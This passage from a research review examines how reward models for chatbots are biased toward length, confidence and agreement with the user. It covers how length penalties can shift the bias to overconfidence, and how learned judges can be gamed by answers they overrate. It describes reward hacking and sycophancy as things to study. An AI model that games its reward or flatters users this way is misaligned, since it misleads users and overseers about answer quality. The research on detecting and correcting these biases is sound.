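To study agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so a suggestion was no good reason for the model's preference to change. The correction fails because users often suggest the correct answer, and a good reward model should then favour agreement. The model's internal representations of useful and harmful agreement point in much the same direction, so removing that direction removes both.

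The corrections had little effect on general accuracy, which was 70.1 per cent before and at least 69.3 per cent after each one. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. With the length correction, the selected answers to general requests improved for four of the five models, and average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Choosing among 64 answers is a stronger test than ranking fixed pairs, but Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on any of the corrected rewards.

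### When one bias replaces another

Several of the same researchers then questioned whether such corrections work at all once a chatbot optimises the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on the score of a leading reward model minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. They used three values of λ and trained four models with each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

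| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, though, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have judged the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

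With λ at 8, adding a 20-token sentence that admits uncertainty lowers the reward by 1.6 points, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: correcting one bias shifts the optimisation to another, correlated attribute. But the experiment covers only one chatbot and one reward model, and it doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. The model may also have become less accurate by dropping useful content to shorten its answers.

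They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Suppose one chatbot pads its answers with repetition, another fills them with warnings about uncertainty, and a developer applies the same length penalty to both. The first may drop the repetition and improve, while the second may drop the warnings and become overconfident. The reward model and its test score are identical in the two cases, so the developer can't use the score to predict the outcome.

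Developers can tell these outcomes apart by optimising the corrected reward and measuring both the true quality of the resulting answers and the attributes they did not try to correct. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported all the evidence needed to tell the outcomes apart. Twelve showed that quality improved after optimisation but didn't track a stated list of other attributes, and five included a case in which quality fell.

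One of those five was Fein and colleagues' own method, which improved quality for four of the five reward models but reduced it for the other. Another was an earlier method that subtracts the overall trend between length and reward. Across all answers to general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot improves its reward by choosing between possible answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers.

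*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects reward models for several attributes at once. People name the attributes, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and the method learns a separate correction to the last layer for each. For a new dataset, it measures how strongly the reward depends on each attribute and combines the corrections that matter most. It doesn't need data on which answers people prefer. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias.

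Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots on an edited reward. In ratings by another language model, these chatbots were less wordy and agreed less with users, while the quality of their answers stayed about the same. This seems to contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that a linear correction can't fix harmful agreement, but that finding came from a stricter test, which used questions with known answers and measured useful and harmful agreement separately. A correction that passes on every named attribute can still shift the bias to an unnamed one.

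### How much carries over from robots?

The coffee robot calculates its distance from the laptop with a formula. If the objects' positions are measured correctly, the distance is correct however strangely the arm moves, so an optimiser can exploit a wrong weight or a missing feature but not the distance itself. A text's accuracy score, however, comes from a learned judge, so a chatbot can raise it either by writing more accurately or by producing answers that the judge overrates.

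*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over many answers, but the bias depends on what the answer contains, so training can increase it.

When judges score the features, their errors weaken the guarantees that make linear rewards attractive in robotics, because the errors add to Brown and Niekum's bound on a learner's possible loss. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and judges that can be wrong by up to 2 points, the reward for a single answer can be wrong by up to 1.8. In the ibuprofen example, a 2-point error in accuracy alone reversed the order of the answers.

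Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, because few answers will exploit errors in all of them. But Go and colleagues used the same language model to score all 13 attributes, and a confident tone could raise its scores for factuality, relevance and helpfulness at once. In that case, adding more attributes would give little extra protection.

Language models differ from robots in degree here, because some robots also relied on learned models to assess their behaviour. Examples include the features that people taught Bobu and colleagues' robot and the reward model that evaluated a robot opening drawers. These cases are a better guide to language models than the experiments in which an engineer gave the robot exact features.

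Some of the robotics findings also apply to language models. The chatbots that Mahmoud's and Lamparth's groups trained got worse while the usual measurements looked good, as happens with reward misidentification in robots. In both fields, it is harmful to leave out features that matter or to use feedback in which two attributes always change together. The evidence that a linear reward works well once its features are right applies less well to language models, because developers can't easily tell whether a feature for text is right. Bobu and colleagues could check their taught features against true values, but Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on their panel. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders, which is roughly how well human graders agree with each other.
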